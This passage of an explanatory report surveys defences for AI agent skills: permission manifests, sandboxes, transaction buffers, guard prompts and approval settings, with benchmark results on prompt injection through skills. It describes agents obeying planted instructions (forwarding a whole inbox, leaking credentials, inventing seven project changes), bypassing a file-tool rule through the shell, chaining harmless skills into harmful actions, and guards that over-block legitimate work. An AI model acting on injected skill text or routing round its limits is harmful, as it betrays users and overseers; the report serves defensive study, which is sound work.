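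Legitimate tasks failed 16 times without SkillGuard and 24 times with it. The entire net increase came from Codex, which completed a fifth fewer tasks with SkillGuard. Pan and colleagues call this decrease slight, but a company would probably switch off checks that reduced its agent's output that much. They suggest the likely cause is that some manifests lacked permissions Codex needed for its way of doing the work. Codex also had by far the largest relative fall in successful attacks, so the same strictness seems to have blocked both attacks and legitimate work on this agent. The task figures come from runs in which the skill contained a contextual attack, so they don't show how often SkillGuard interrupts a clean skill.

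SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7% on average. The average running time rose from 190 to 365 seconds on Codex and from 258 to 343 on Gemini CLI, but fell from 338 to 193 on Claude Code, which tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked it. In one case, the user wanted a summary of recent changes to a project that had no recorded history. Without SkillGuard, the agent followed the planted instructions, invented seven past changes and spent 1,184 seconds on them. With SkillGuard, it reported after 80 seconds that it could not do the task.

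### Harm inside the scope

Attacks that got past SkillGuard often needed only the permissions already in the manifest. An altered email skill instructed the agent to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". The skill already had permission to send email, so SkillGuard did not block the forwarding. Another attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document, using the same permission to write files as an ordinary edit.

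Pan and colleagues propose limiting network permissions to named websites or network addresses. This would have stopped an upload to an unknown server even if the skill were allowed to use the web, but probably not the email attack, because the forwarded messages would go through the same email service as legitimate ones. To stop that attack, the manifest would need to limit the recipients. No limit on network addresses or folders would help with the altered document.

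The results also depend on the manifest being honest. The researchers wrote each manifest from the clean skill, so the test resembles an attack in which someone tampers with a skill after a trustworthy person has stated what it needs. An attacker who publishes a new skill also writes its manifest, so the host program depends on a reviewer to question permissions the skill doesn't appear to need, such as web access for a document editor.

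All the attacks in the test were deliberate. A mis-generalised skill is more like the email case, because the harmful action is one the skill is supposed to take. SkillGuard would let the disk-cleaning skill delete the team's results if its manifest permitted deletion in that folder. The production machine's default policy could still forbid the deletion, since a skill's scope includes only what the workspace also permits. An administrator would have to set that policy, but could do so for all skills at once, without knowing about the fault in this one.

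### Approvals are permissions too

When a user approves an action and the host program remembers the answer, the user has created a new permission. Its scope depends on how the host program generalises from that action. Suppose the user approves a command that deletes old files from the temporary folder and selects "Don't ask again". The same prompt could lead the host program to allow only that exact command, any deletion in that folder, or any use of the delete command.

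In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025), Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko showed that a malicious skill could exploit a user's earlier approvals in a popular coding agent. When the user chose "Don't ask again" for a harmless action, the approval could carry over to closely related harmful ones.

SkillGuard offers three answers to a permission request: allow once, allow for this session or deny. A session approval keeps the limits of the original manifest entry, so permission to write in one folder does not become permission to write anywhere. This prevents the host program from widening an approval by itself, but the approval can still be too broad if the manifest entry was.

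Approval fatigue, the tendency to accept prompts without reading them when there are too many, makes broad approvals attractive. One response is OpenAI's *Auto-review* in Codex, which sends requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user. The main agent keeps the same file and network limits, and the reviewer doesn't examine actions that those limits already allow. If the temporary folder were inside the workspace, the reviewer would not check the disk-cleaning skill's deletions. A reviewer agent doesn't develop approval fatigue, but a request to delete old temporary files would look as harmless to it as to a person.

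Another response is that narrower scopes need fewer prompts, even though they put more actions out of bounds. A host program that has no scope for a skill must either ask about every risky action or ask about none. With a precise scope, it can run the expected actions without asking and prompt only for the exceptions. If the disk-cleaning skill runs twenty times a day on the test machines, asking before each run produces 100 prompts in a working week, while the manifest given earlier reduces that to none.

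The argument depends on how well the manifest fits the work. If the manifest omits permissions that legitimate tasks need, the host program must either block those tasks, as probably happened on Codex, or ask the user about them, which brings back the prompts. Neither SkillScope nor SkillGuard tested the argument on people. Wu and colleagues approved the necessary operations in advance, and Pan and colleagues automatically approved every request that a manifest covered. SkillGuard's gains therefore came from the scope alone, without a user checking requests.

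Pan and colleagues infer that their results are a lower bound, because a real user might also refuse some suspicious requests that the manifest covers. This inference holds only if SkillGuard always blocks undeclared actions, as it did in the test. They also describe a version that asks the user about undeclared actions, and a tired user might approve attacks that the test version stopped.

A narrow scope can also make the remaining prompts more informative. When the disk-cleaning skill first reached the production machine, the host program could display a prompt stating that the skill had run only on test machines and requesting permission to delete files on a production machine. Unlike the thirty requests the operator had already accepted, this one would identify the important change, the move from test to production. The operator would still have to find out what the folder contains.

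## Sandboxes: what shares one, and what it can contain

A permission scope works only if the host program can determine what a command will do, which is hard when the command runs a script. A sandbox instead limits the environment in which the script runs. The script can attempt anything, but it can't access files outside the sandbox, and its connections to blocked addresses fail.

### What a sandbox restricts

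A sandbox can restrict four kinds of access:

- **Files:** which folders the code can read and which it can change.
- **Network:** which addresses it can contact, if any.
- **Processes:** which programs it can start, how much memory and processor time they get, and whether it can see or stop programs outside.
- **Credentials:** which passwords, keys and access tokens are within its reach.

Credentials need separate treatment because many are not in files. Programs often receive them as environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. Li and colleagues point out that reading these variables leaves no trace in a record of file access, which makes the theft harder to detect. A sandbox should therefore start without environment variables and add only those the skill needs. According to Xia and colleagues, Hermes Agent lets a skill declare the variables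 it needs, and the host program controls which ones enter the sandbox.

Code can steal private files only if it can both read them and send them over a network. In July 2026, a malicious skill on the marketplace skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected login keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines. Limiting either file access or network access would have stopped most of that theft.

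The invented disk-cleaning skill needs a sandbox with the temporary folder, one log file and the program that reports free space. If the skill goes wrong, it can't damage anything outside the sandbox. It can still delete the team's results, because they are in the temporary folder, which the skill needs to do its job.

### Four ways to isolate code

Isolation methods differ mainly in how much the code shares with the machine. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices. If two programs share a kernel, a flaw in the kernel may expose one program to the other.

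| Method | What separates the code from the machine | What it still shares | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel refuses forbidden requests from the process | The kernel and usually the installed programs | Almost no delay |
| Container, such as Docker | The code gets its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel | A short start-up and disk space for its own system files |
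| WebAssembly | A runtime executes the code and offers only the functions that the host supplies | The runtime's process | A very fast start, but many ordinary scripts need changes to run |
| Small virtual machine | The code gets its own kernel, which the processor keeps apart | The hardware and a thin layer of control software | A fraction of a second and some extra memory |

Operating-system rules suit coding agents on a user's own computer, because the agent can keep using the tools already installed there. A company that runs strangers' skills on shared servers has more reason to pay for virtual machines.

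Jiang and colleagues name containers and WebAssembly as options for skills and say only that their overhead varies. Amazon says that Firecracker, its small virtual machine, can start running code in as little as 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory to what the system inside it uses. Ten starts in a row at that speed would take 1.25 seconds, less than 1% of the 190 seconds that an average run in the SkillGuard tests took on Codex without SkillGuard. Installing each skill's software separately probably adds more overhead than the isolation, and preventing skills from seeing each other's files may be a bigger drawback still.

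### One sandbox per skill, session or tier

Jiang and colleagues ask whether each skill should have its own sandbox, whether all skills in a session should share one, or whether sandboxing should follow the trust tiers. They leave the question open and test none of the three options.

Consider two more invented skills. `read-statements` lists a user's travel expenses from bank statements and needs no network. `exchange-rates` looks up currency rates on the internet and needs no private files. Together they can convert the expenses into euros. Now suppose the author of `exchange-rates` wrote its script to upload any documents it finds. On its own the script finds none. If P(s) is the set of permissions that skill s needs, a sandbox shared by both skills has to allow

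P(read-statements) ∪ P(exchange-rates).

All code in the shared sandbox can then read the statements and reach the internet, although neither skill needed both powers.

With **one sandbox per skill**, the malicious script can upload only what the host program gives it, perhaps a list of amounts and currencies. But `read-statements` can no longer leave a spreadsheet in a shared folder for the next skill, so the host program has to copy files between sandboxes, and somebody has to decide which ones. Li and colleagues consider tight sandboxes incompatible with document-processing skills that legitimately read and write files anywhere in a project. Ten skills also need ten environments, and the host program has to track which skill each command belongs to, which most agents don't record.

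**One sandbox per session** has to start only once and lets legitimate skills share files freely. It protects the rest of the computer, and if the host program discards it afterwards, it also protects later sessions. Within the session, though, a bad skill can reach everything that any other skill was given or has produced, and this exposure grows as the session goes on. If three skills need private files and two others need the network, six pairs of skills can combine access to private files with access to the network. The host program could cut off the network for the whole session, as Codex does by default on a user's computer, but then `exchange-rates` wouldn't work.

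**Sandboxing by tier** could mean that all skills at one level share a sandbox, or only that they get the same kind of sandbox. Jiang and colleagues' wording allows either. If the skills share one, a company needs at most four sandboxes, and an unvetted skill can't reach the files of a vendor-certified one. But a tier measures trust, not which permissions are dangerous together. If `read-statements` and `exchange-rates` have both earned the top tier, they share a sandbox that has the permissions of both, and a company would keep its most valuable files there too. A malicious skill that behaves well until it is promoted gains the most from this. Legitimate skills at different tiers can no longer share a folder, and a promoted skill moves into an environment where nobody has tried it.

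Li and colleagues propose a variant in which the sandbox's strictness depends on the capabilities a skill declares. This fits the problem better, because the declarations would show that one skill reads private files and the other uses the network. However, they observe that without a mandatory manifest, neither a user nor an auditor can tell whether a given sandbox is adequate.

A company could get much of the benefit with two sandboxes, one for skills that read private data and one for skills that use the network. Only what passes between them would need checking. That seems a better default than one shared sandbox per session, though nobody appears to have measured it against the alternatives.

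### Harmless skills that do harm together

Separate sandboxes still leave a route between skills, because the model reads the output of one skill and then writes the command for the next. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often skills that look safe one at a time lead to a harmful action through this route. All actions took place in mock environments, and a trial counted as harmful only if the environment's state changed, not if the model merely described a dangerous step.

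The researchers first paired a skill that could only look things up with a skill that could act. For example, one might list access rights and the other change them. The 150 cases also covered device control, network settings and scheduled tasks, and each ran five times per condition. The acting skill had to change the same target that the look-up skill had found. Averaged over nine models, the harmful outcome occurred in none of the trials with the look-up skill alone, 1.4% with the acting skill alone and 33.6% with both. The requests in these trials described ordinary work and did not tell the agent to chain the two skills. Spelling out both steps raised the rate only to 35.9%, so the agents mostly made the connection unprompted.

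Single skills have rates near zero largely because of how they are scored. A look-up skill can't change anything, and an acting skill on its own has no discovered target to act on. The differences between models are more informative.

| Model | Acted on a target that another skill found | Installed a harmful skill after an endorsement | Approved risky requests: unrelated context, then strong advice |
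|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 91.5% | Not tested | 26.9%, then 43.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100% | 19.4%, then 47.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | Not tested | 2.9%, then 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 10.0%, then 35.0% |
| GLM-5 | 26.4% | Not tested | 20.1%, then 52.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.5% | Not tested | 10.5%, then 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 9.5%, then 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 2.0%, then 17.6% |
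| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100% | 8.7%, then 13.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | Not tested | Not tested | 47.3%, then 88.4% |

In the test behind the endorsement column, a security-review skill first gave a favourable assessment, and the agent could then install a harmful skill. The five models installed it in 1.1% of trials on average without the endorsement and 83.9% with it. Claude Opus 4.5 never acted on a target from another skill but installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials, so good results on one kind of combination are weak evidence of how a model will do on the other. Metere proposes that the host program not let the agent install skills during a session, which would prevent this harm whatever the model concluded from the review.

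The approval test used 118 decisions in areas such as finance, privacy and staffing. On average, the models approved 15.7% of risky requests when the context was unrelated and 34.0% after a skill had given a strong but non-binding assessment. In their abstract, Xie and colleagues instead report a 71.8% increase, which is the relative rise from 15.7% to 27.0%, the approval rate when the context was an ordinary task description with no advice from another skill. That increase shows that context affects approvals, but it doesn't show that skills become dangerous in combination.

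For a whole library, Xie and colleagues offer a rough formula. If there are N possible paths through the skills and each has an average risk r of being followed and ending in harm, then the chance of at least one harmful outcome is

R = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

Twenty skills form 380 ordered pairs, so a 0.1% risk per pair makes R about 32%. The formula assumes that paths fail independently, though Xie and colleagues don't claim that real failures do, and most pairs of skills never appear in the same session. It still shows why reviewing skills one at a time becomes less informative as a company's library grows, since doubling the number of skills roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

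Xie and colleagues did not compare shared sandboxes with separate ones. In their tests the danger came from text in the model's context, such as the name of a target or a favourable review, so running the scripts in separate sandboxes would probably have made little difference.

The same applies to the bank statements. Even if the two scripts never share a folder, the model has read the expenses and can include them in a request to `exchange-rates`. One remedy is to narrow the skill's interface. Jiang and colleagues recommend structured inputs and outputs, and a skill that accepts only two currency codes and a date leaves little room for account details. Another remedy is to run the skill in its own context window, which can keep its instructions apart from the private data. The Agent Skills header has an optional field for requesting this, but Li and colleagues note that the specification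 doesn't define what a host program must do with the field.

### Instructions in plain language

A skill with no scripts has no code of its own to sandbox. Jiang and colleagues describe the context window as the environment in which such a skill runs. The only boundary there is the model's tendency to follow some text and ignore the rest, and prompt injection regularly breaks it. The skill takes effect through the model's tool calls, so the sandbox has to surround every tool the agent can use, whether or not a skill's script is running.

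Xia and colleagues found that a limit covering only some tools could be bypassed through the shell in Deep Agents, an open-source agent from the company LangChain. They gave the agent a skill that produced a report by adding three numbers. Its helper script could also overwrite a protected file. A rule barred the agent's file tools from writing to that file, and an attempt through those tools failed, but running the script from the shell made the same change. When the researchers required approval for every shell command, rejecting the harmful command kept the file intact, and approving the harmless one produced the correct total.

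A script stood in for the model and proposed the commands in this test, so the test shows how the controls behave but not how often a real agent would find the gap. LangChain documents that the rule covers only the file tools, but a user who relied on it could still lose the file through a shell command. The approval gate closed this gap only by bringing back a prompt for each shell command. An operating-system rule or a container that made the file read-only would have protected it from both the file tools and the shell without prompting anyone.

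Some actions, such as the commands embedded in a Claude Code skill, start outside the agent's tool calls. Xia and colleagues would route these through the same controls as the agent's other actions. Actions can also take effect outside the sandbox. An agent in a tightly sealed container can still send email if the host program offers a tool for it, because the mail service is on another computer. Limits on remote services have to come from the tool or the account it uses, for example an account that can write drafts but not send them.

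Sandboxes also have to be configured correctly. In 2026, agents in misconfigured test environments reached real systems, though those cases did not involve skills.

### Sandboxes in agent products

Users often have to switch isolation on themselves. Claude Code's isolation modes are optional, and Li and colleagues note that the tool had none when Anthropic introduced the skill format.

A sandbox, like a precise permission scope, can reduce approval prompts because the agent can run commands inside the boundary without asking. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code.

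The reduction is large, and the mechanism makes it believable. But the figure comes from a vendor and describes its own staff, covers coding work in general rather than skills, and counts prompts rather than harm. It also doesn't show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. With fewer prompts, the position of the boundary matters more, because the operator gets no chance to stop a deletion inside it.

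### Files that outlive the sandbox

A host program can discard a sandbox after a session, but it has to keep the work. If the agent edited a project, the host must keep the project folder and everything the agent wrote there, including any changes to the standing instructions that many agents read each time they start. These instructions are usually in files named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

Li and colleagues stress that deleting the skill does not undo such a change. The agent cannot tell which lines the user wrote and which a skill inserted, so someone has to inspect the file as well. Settings files carry a similar risk because the host program applies them without any judgement by the model. Check Point Research, a security group, found that settings supplied with a code project could take effect in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Newer versions fix the flaw.

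Protecting these files takes little effort. The host program can make them read-only inside the sandbox and ask the user before any change. Alternatively, it can store a checksum of each file (a short code computed from its content) and raise an alarm if the code no longer matches. Li and colleagues expect few extra prompts, since hardly any legitimate skill needs to change an agent's standing instructions without the user's knowledge.

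Their estimate fits skills from a marketplace better than agents that learn. An agent that distils skills from its own runs has to save them somewhere that lasts, and a saved skill influences later sessions just as a line in AGENTS.md does. This can cause harm even without an attacker. After a month on the test machines, an agent might note in good faith, in a shared instruction file, that everything in the temporary folder is disposable. An agent on the production machine would then read that as guidance, even if nobody had installed the disk-cleaning skill there. A folder for learned skills should therefore have the same protection as the standing instructions. The agent could write new skills and notes to a holding area, and they would reach later sessions only after a check.

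### Holding a write until it is confirmed

A sandbox limits where a skill can do damage, and a transaction buffer can prevent some of the damage inside the sandbox from becoming permanent. Metere's buffer holds a file change in memory, and the host program commits the change to disk only if the operation succeeds and the log has recorded it.

A database transaction that the host program can still cancel is reversible in the same way. Sending an email, posting in public, transferring money on a blockchain and deleting a file from someone else's server are irreversible.

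The host program treats a write as reversible if it sent the write through the buffer and as irreversible otherwise, so it doesn't have to analyse what a command does to the disk. This rule is simple to enforce but awkward for scripts, which normally write straight to the disk. A container can help by collecting a script's changes in a separate layer, which the host program can examine and then keep or throw away.

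For irreversible actions, Metere replaces the buffer with four recorded steps: the agent's request, a decision, the execution and a final entry that links the records. The decision can come from a person, a written policy or a remote service. If a person doesn't answer in time, the request is refused by default. These steps can't undo an action, so the protection depends entirely on the decision.

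A host program could try to extend the buffer to emails by holding them in an outbox until the session ends. This works unless someone is waiting for the message or the agent's next step depends on the result of the delayed action. For example, an agent that needs a payment confirmation before it can book a room must either make the payment for real or stop.

Buffers have a weakness with reversible actions too. A commit in Metere's design depends on the operation having succeeded, and a mis-generalised skill usually completes its operation successfully but does the wrong thing. If a skill writes incorrect figures into a spreadsheet, the write completes, the log matches and the host program commits it. The buffer helps only if somebody looks at the result before the commit or the host program keeps the old copy long enough afterwards. Even then, restoring the spreadsheet doesn't recall an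 invoice that another program has already created from the wrong figures.

Metere's list of capabilities puts deletion among the irreversible writes, so the buffer would not protect the team's results from the disk-cleaning skill.

When an agent cannot roll back a mistake, it may be able to compensate for it, for example by requesting a refund for a wrong payment. Jiang and colleagues argue that a skill written for such recovery must be at least as trusted as the skill whose mistakes it repairs, because it works in the same environment and may have to reverse that skill's actions. A recovery skill for payments would thus need access to the payment account, and every other skill in a shared sandbox would also gain that access.

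## How existing agents fare when given harmful skills

When an agent loads a harmful skill, the model may decline to follow it, or the host program may block the resulting action. A refusal depends on the model recognising the harm, so a differently worded attack may get past it. The host program can block the action even when the attack has fooled the model. Most tests record only whether the harmful action happened, so they do not distinguish refusals from blocks. An agent that fails before it reaches the harmful step also looks safe in these tests. Nearly all of them use malicious skills, so they provide little evidence about skills that an agent learned in good faith.

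### What models refuse by themselves

The benchmark in *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) later supplied the attacks for the SkillGuard test. The researchers planted harmful instructions in 23 legitimate skills and paired them with ordinary user tasks, which gave 202 cases. The "obvious" cases include deleting the whole file system. The "contextual" cases involve an action, such as uploading a backup to an outside server, that might be routine in one company and a leak in another. The researchers ran the cases in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, and counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the planted instruction.

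The table gives the results for the obvious cases. For the last column, the researchers tried the same instruction at five places in the skill file and counted an attack as successful if any of the five runs succeeded.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
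| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The two columns use different sets of attacks, so small gaps between them mean little. Haiku 4.5 is the smallest of the three Claude models, so resistance did not simply rise with general ability. Its rate may be low partly because it left work unfinished, as Pan and colleagues concluded about the same model in their own tests.

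In the contextual cases, agents without guidance carried out 41.0% (Haiku 4.5) to 79.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the planted instructions. These rates probably overstate the harm, because some companies would want the backup.

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with published skills. From 175,891 skills on two marketplaces, the researchers selected 263 that look normal but hide a risk. Of these, 139 are plainly malicious, and 124 are risky only if the user has not authorised what they do. Each skill came with an ordinary task that the agent could complete safely. The researchers tested fifteen combinations of thirteen models with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with one run per task. They counted an attempt as harmful even if the test sandbox stopped its effects, so the results measure what the agents tried to do.

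The share of harmful runs ranged from 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. On average, agents acted harmfully with 22.0% of the plainly malicious skills and 35.6% of the context-dependent ones. All the agents were given an extra instruction to put the user's goal above the skill's and to consider that the skill might hide risks, so agents with their ordinary settings may do worse.

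The researchers also recorded how each run ended. The table shows six of the fifteen combinations, rounded to whole percentages. The remaining runs failed for technical reasons.

| Model and product | Harmful, no warning | Harmful despite a warning | Warned and stopped | Warned and finished safely | Finished safely, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 14% | 3% | 22% | 54% | 5% |
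| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 13% | 5% | 38% | 36% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 18% | 3% | 17% | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 17% | 3% | 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 19% | 8% | 0% | 64% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 49% | 4% | 0% | 16% | 26% |

Haiku 4.5 finished more than a quarter of its tasks safely without mentioning any risk. It may have recognised the danger or happened to take another route, but in either case the user would not learn that the skill was dangerous. Sonnet 4.6 often abandoned the user's task even though there was a safe way to complete it, whereas GPT-5.4 usually found the safe way.

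Liu, Hui and colleagues conclude that safety depends on both the model and the product that runs it. Their evidence that the model matters is much stronger. GLM 5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, acted harmfully in 18.6% of runs in Codex and 20.9% in Claude Code. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 33.5% and 30.0%. They credit Claude Code with making agents stop, but GLM 5.1 stopped in only 6% of its runs there, so the Claude models' high stopping rates probably come mainly from the models.

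The rate of harmful behavior also varied with the kind of attack. Agents acted harmfully in 18.5% of the cases where a skill's main aim was to send data out, but in about 50% where the skill tried to obtain new credentials or to change how the agent makes decisions, for example by telling it to skip confirmations. Agents warned the user in only 19% of the decision-making cases, which is a serious weakness for any control that relies on the model to ask before it acts.

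### Adding warnings and guards

A company can try to make an agent more likely to refuse by adding a security rule to the system prompt. Schmotz and colleagues compared rules that forbade the planted action, rules that allowed it and no rule. The table gives averages for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Rule in the system prompt | Planted action carried out | The same, with an extra sentence in the skill's description |
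|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action allowed | 43.1% | 50.1% |

A rule forbidding the action cut successful attacks by nearly half, but agents also failed to carry out more than half of the actions that the company had explicitly allowed. When the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description, the rule lost almost all of its benefit (last column).

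Liu, Hui and colleagues tried a guard skill, a set of safety instructions in the same format as any other skill. Across four models, the average share of harmful runs fell from 33.9% to 31.0% when the agent could decide whether to load the guard, and to 18.1% when the host program always loaded it. The optional version did little because an agent has to suspect something before it consults the guard.

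The compulsory version was also too cautious in 22.5% of runs on a separate set of 40 harmless skills, compared with 1.9% for the optional one. If agents used 100,000 skills and 0.16% were malicious (the lower rate in the earlier scanner example), the compulsory guard would prevent about 25 harmful runs and interfere with about 22,500 legitimate ones. Skills that are risky only in some contexts are more common, so the real ratio would be less extreme, but a company would still be unlikely to accept the guard for every skill. It could load the guard only for skills in the lower trust tiers.

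*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (2026) tests a guardian, a second agent that runs the same model as the main one, on 48 attacks from Skill-Inject. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, 7.2% of attacks succeeded under one version of the guardian and 12.9% under another. For comparison, *Prompt Injection Attack Mitigation on Skill-Inject 139 sandboxes (full set)*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists success rates of 36% without protection and 23–27% with a security rule in the system prompt.

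The guardian interfered little with legitimate work. According to Wizwand's *Legitimate Task Completion on Skill-Inject 100 sandbox*, Sonnet 4.5 completed 80% of its tasks without a guardian and 83–87% with one. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 88% to 81–84%, and NVIDIA's Nemotron from 72% to 66–67%. A guardian looks more promising than a warning, but it still relies on a model's judgement, and an attack that deceives the main agent may also deceive a second copy of the same model.

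### Tracing a skill's text to a command

A study of the host program has to separate its checks from the model's caution. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, published in September 2026, does this by using one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in eleven open-source agents: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Hermes Agent, Pochi, Kimi Code CLI, Qwen Code, Cline, Pi Coding Agent, Mistral Vibe, DB-GPT and Agent Zero. The researchers built a tool, TrustProbe, that follows text from a skill file to operations that could do damage:

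1. TrustProbe searches the agent's source code for sensitive functions, such as those that run commands, change files or contact network addresses. It then traces backwards to find the code that calls them. This gave 1,566 paths.
2. For each path, a language model writes a skill with a plausible task. TrustProbe puts a unique marker in a part of the skill that its author controls.
3. The agent loads the skill in the usual way, in a fresh session, while TrustProbe records every sensitive call, the values passed to it and the route through the code.
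4. If the test fails, a model revises the skill's task, header, instructions or input values and tries again. Each group of paths that lead to the same function gets at most eight rounds or fifteen minutes.

TrustProbe confirms that a skill controls path c only if three conditions hold:

confirmed(c) = reached(c) ∧ tainted(c) ∧ framed(c).

"Reached" means the agent called the sensitive function, "tainted" means the values it passed included the marker, and "framed" means the call followed the traced path. The researchers then looked for a visible effect, such as a new test file or a request arriving at their own server.

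The study found 104 paths that met all these requirements, with at least one in every agent. Skills could run commands through 49 of them, disclose files through 27, change files through 22, send network requests through five and inject code through one. OpenClaw had the most paths, with 24.

The 104 are better understood as unguarded routes for attack than as successful attacks. In one OpenClaw example, the user asked the agent to follow the skill, and the skill made it write a harmless marker to a file. Running commands is a normal part of using skills, and a cautious model would have no reason to refuse this one. The test shows that the host program would not have stopped a harmful command, but not that every model would issue one. The number of routes also depends on how many tools an agent has, so it is a poor way to rank the agents.

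Of 2,963 runs with 633 published skills, 743 (25.1%) used one of the routes. Most of those skills are presumably harmless, so closing the routes altogether would break legitimate work. The researchers also made small changes to copies of 15 of the skills, which turned all 15 into complete attacks. Some of these attacks sent login details to a server the researchers controlled.

When the researchers pasted the same instructions into an ordinary user message, only 33 of the 104 attacks worked. They attribute the difference to how agents present skills. OpenClaw, for example, lists installed skills under a heading that labels them mandatory and tells the model to follow any that match the task. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the attacks were included only after they had succeeded as skills, some after several revisions. The researchers did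 not rerun the skill versions alongside the messages.

### What the eleven agents leave unchecked

The researchers also searched the agents' code for anything that checks a skill's text or records where it came from. Four agents clean up a skill's name and description so they cannot disrupt the layout of the system prompt, but this does not filter harmful content. Two scan skills at installation, but OpenClaw's scanner skips SKILL.md and Hermes Agent's only matches word patterns. Three agents check shell commands for dangerous patterns, but these checks cannot distinguish a user's commands from a skill's.

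In three agents, the host program does take account of the fact that something comes from a skill. Each uses this information to grant permission and none uses it to deny permission:

- Qwen Code turns the tools listed in a skill's `allowed-tools` field into rules that approve those tools automatically.
- OpenClaw has a setting that trusts programs bundled with an installed skill, so they run without a prompt.
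- Pochi classes the loading of a skill as a read-only action and approves it automatically.

Pochi's rule is the least serious, because it only lets the agent read the instructions without asking. OpenClaw's setting can let a stranger's program run. Trust tiers also give some skills more freedom because of their provenance, but only after someone has checked who vouches for them, whereas these three agents require only that the skill be installed. A host program that can identify a skill's bundled program well enough to approve it could also require a prompt before running it.

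### What approval settings block

The main test used the most permissive settings. None of the eleven agents turns on a sandbox by default, although DB-GPT isolates the code it executes. The researchers then repeated the attacks with the strictest approval settings that worked without a person present, so any action that needed approval did not go ahead. Eight agents had such settings, which covered 89 of the 104 routes.

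| Agent | Worked with permissive settings | Still worked with strict settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 24 | 22 |
| OpenCode | 17 | 0 |
| Hermes Agent | 16 | 1 |
| Kimi Code CLI | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen Code | 8 | 1 |
| Cline | 7 | 0 |
| Pi Coding Agent | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Vibe | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 89 | 31 |

Of the 58 attacks that no longer worked, 40 left clear evidence that the host program had blocked them. The other 18 did not recur, perhaps because the model took another route, and *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* does not credit the approval settings with stopping them. Since the model and the skills stayed the same, the 40 blocked attacks are good evidence that a host program can stop a harmful action that the model would otherwise take.

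In nine of the 31 remaining cases, the setting covered the action but the host program never checked the setting. Kimi Code CLI accepted rules that forbade certain tools but did not load them at startup. OpenClaw checked approvals for two of its ways of running commands, but not for the default local one. An operator who wrote such a rule would have had no protection and no sign that the rule wasn't working.

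In the other 22 cases, the setting worked as designed but did not cover the action. Nineteen of these involved OpenClaw, because its approvals apply to commands but not to the tools that read and write files. Hermes Agent blocked its terminal but had a file-search tool that started a shell internally. Attacks that disclosed files still succeeded most often, in 14 of 20 cases, partly because several agents treat reading as safe. A sandbox around every tool would close these gaps if it also blocked access to private files.

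The strict settings must also have stopped legitimate actions, since nobody was there to approve them. The study did not measure how many. It also did not test what a person would have approved, so the 40 blocks show only that the mechanism works when every request for approval is denied.

### Defences at each stage

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested defences on their own system, SkillSec-Eval, rather than on agents that people use. They combined malicious skills with 327 harmless ones and tested each stage separately, from admission to execution.

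| Stage and attack | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Search: fifteen near-copies of one malicious skill | 93.2% | 26.6% |
| Search: harmful behaviour behind a fitting description | 61.1% | 9.8% |
| Choice of skill: invented recommendations | 45.6% | 8.7% |
| Choice of skill: planted instructions in the description | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Execution: unsafe sequences of actions | 100% | 23.0% |

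The two search attacks counted as successful if a malicious skill appeared among the five candidates shown to the model, whether or not the skill then did anything. At admission, fixed rules alone let in 52.9% of the malicious skills. Rules combined with a language model let in 7.9%, but also rejected 20% of the harmless skills.

In the execution test, a monitor in the host program tracked sensitive data from one action to the next and blocked forbidden calls. Every attack succeeded without the monitor and 23% succeeded with it, so the improvement probably came from blocking and not from a more cautious model. The 23% is hard to reconcile with the report that the monitor caught 87% of policy violations. Some harmful sequences must have broken no rule it checked, or continued after a violation.

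For the results on the choice of skill, Badhe and Tiwari name Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model when they describe the set-up, but Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much older model, when they report the results. The rates therefore cannot show how well a current model resists invented recommendations.

SkillGuard's smaller reduction in successful attacks is more realistic evidence for enforcement, because it ran in products that people use.

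### How far to trust the attack tests

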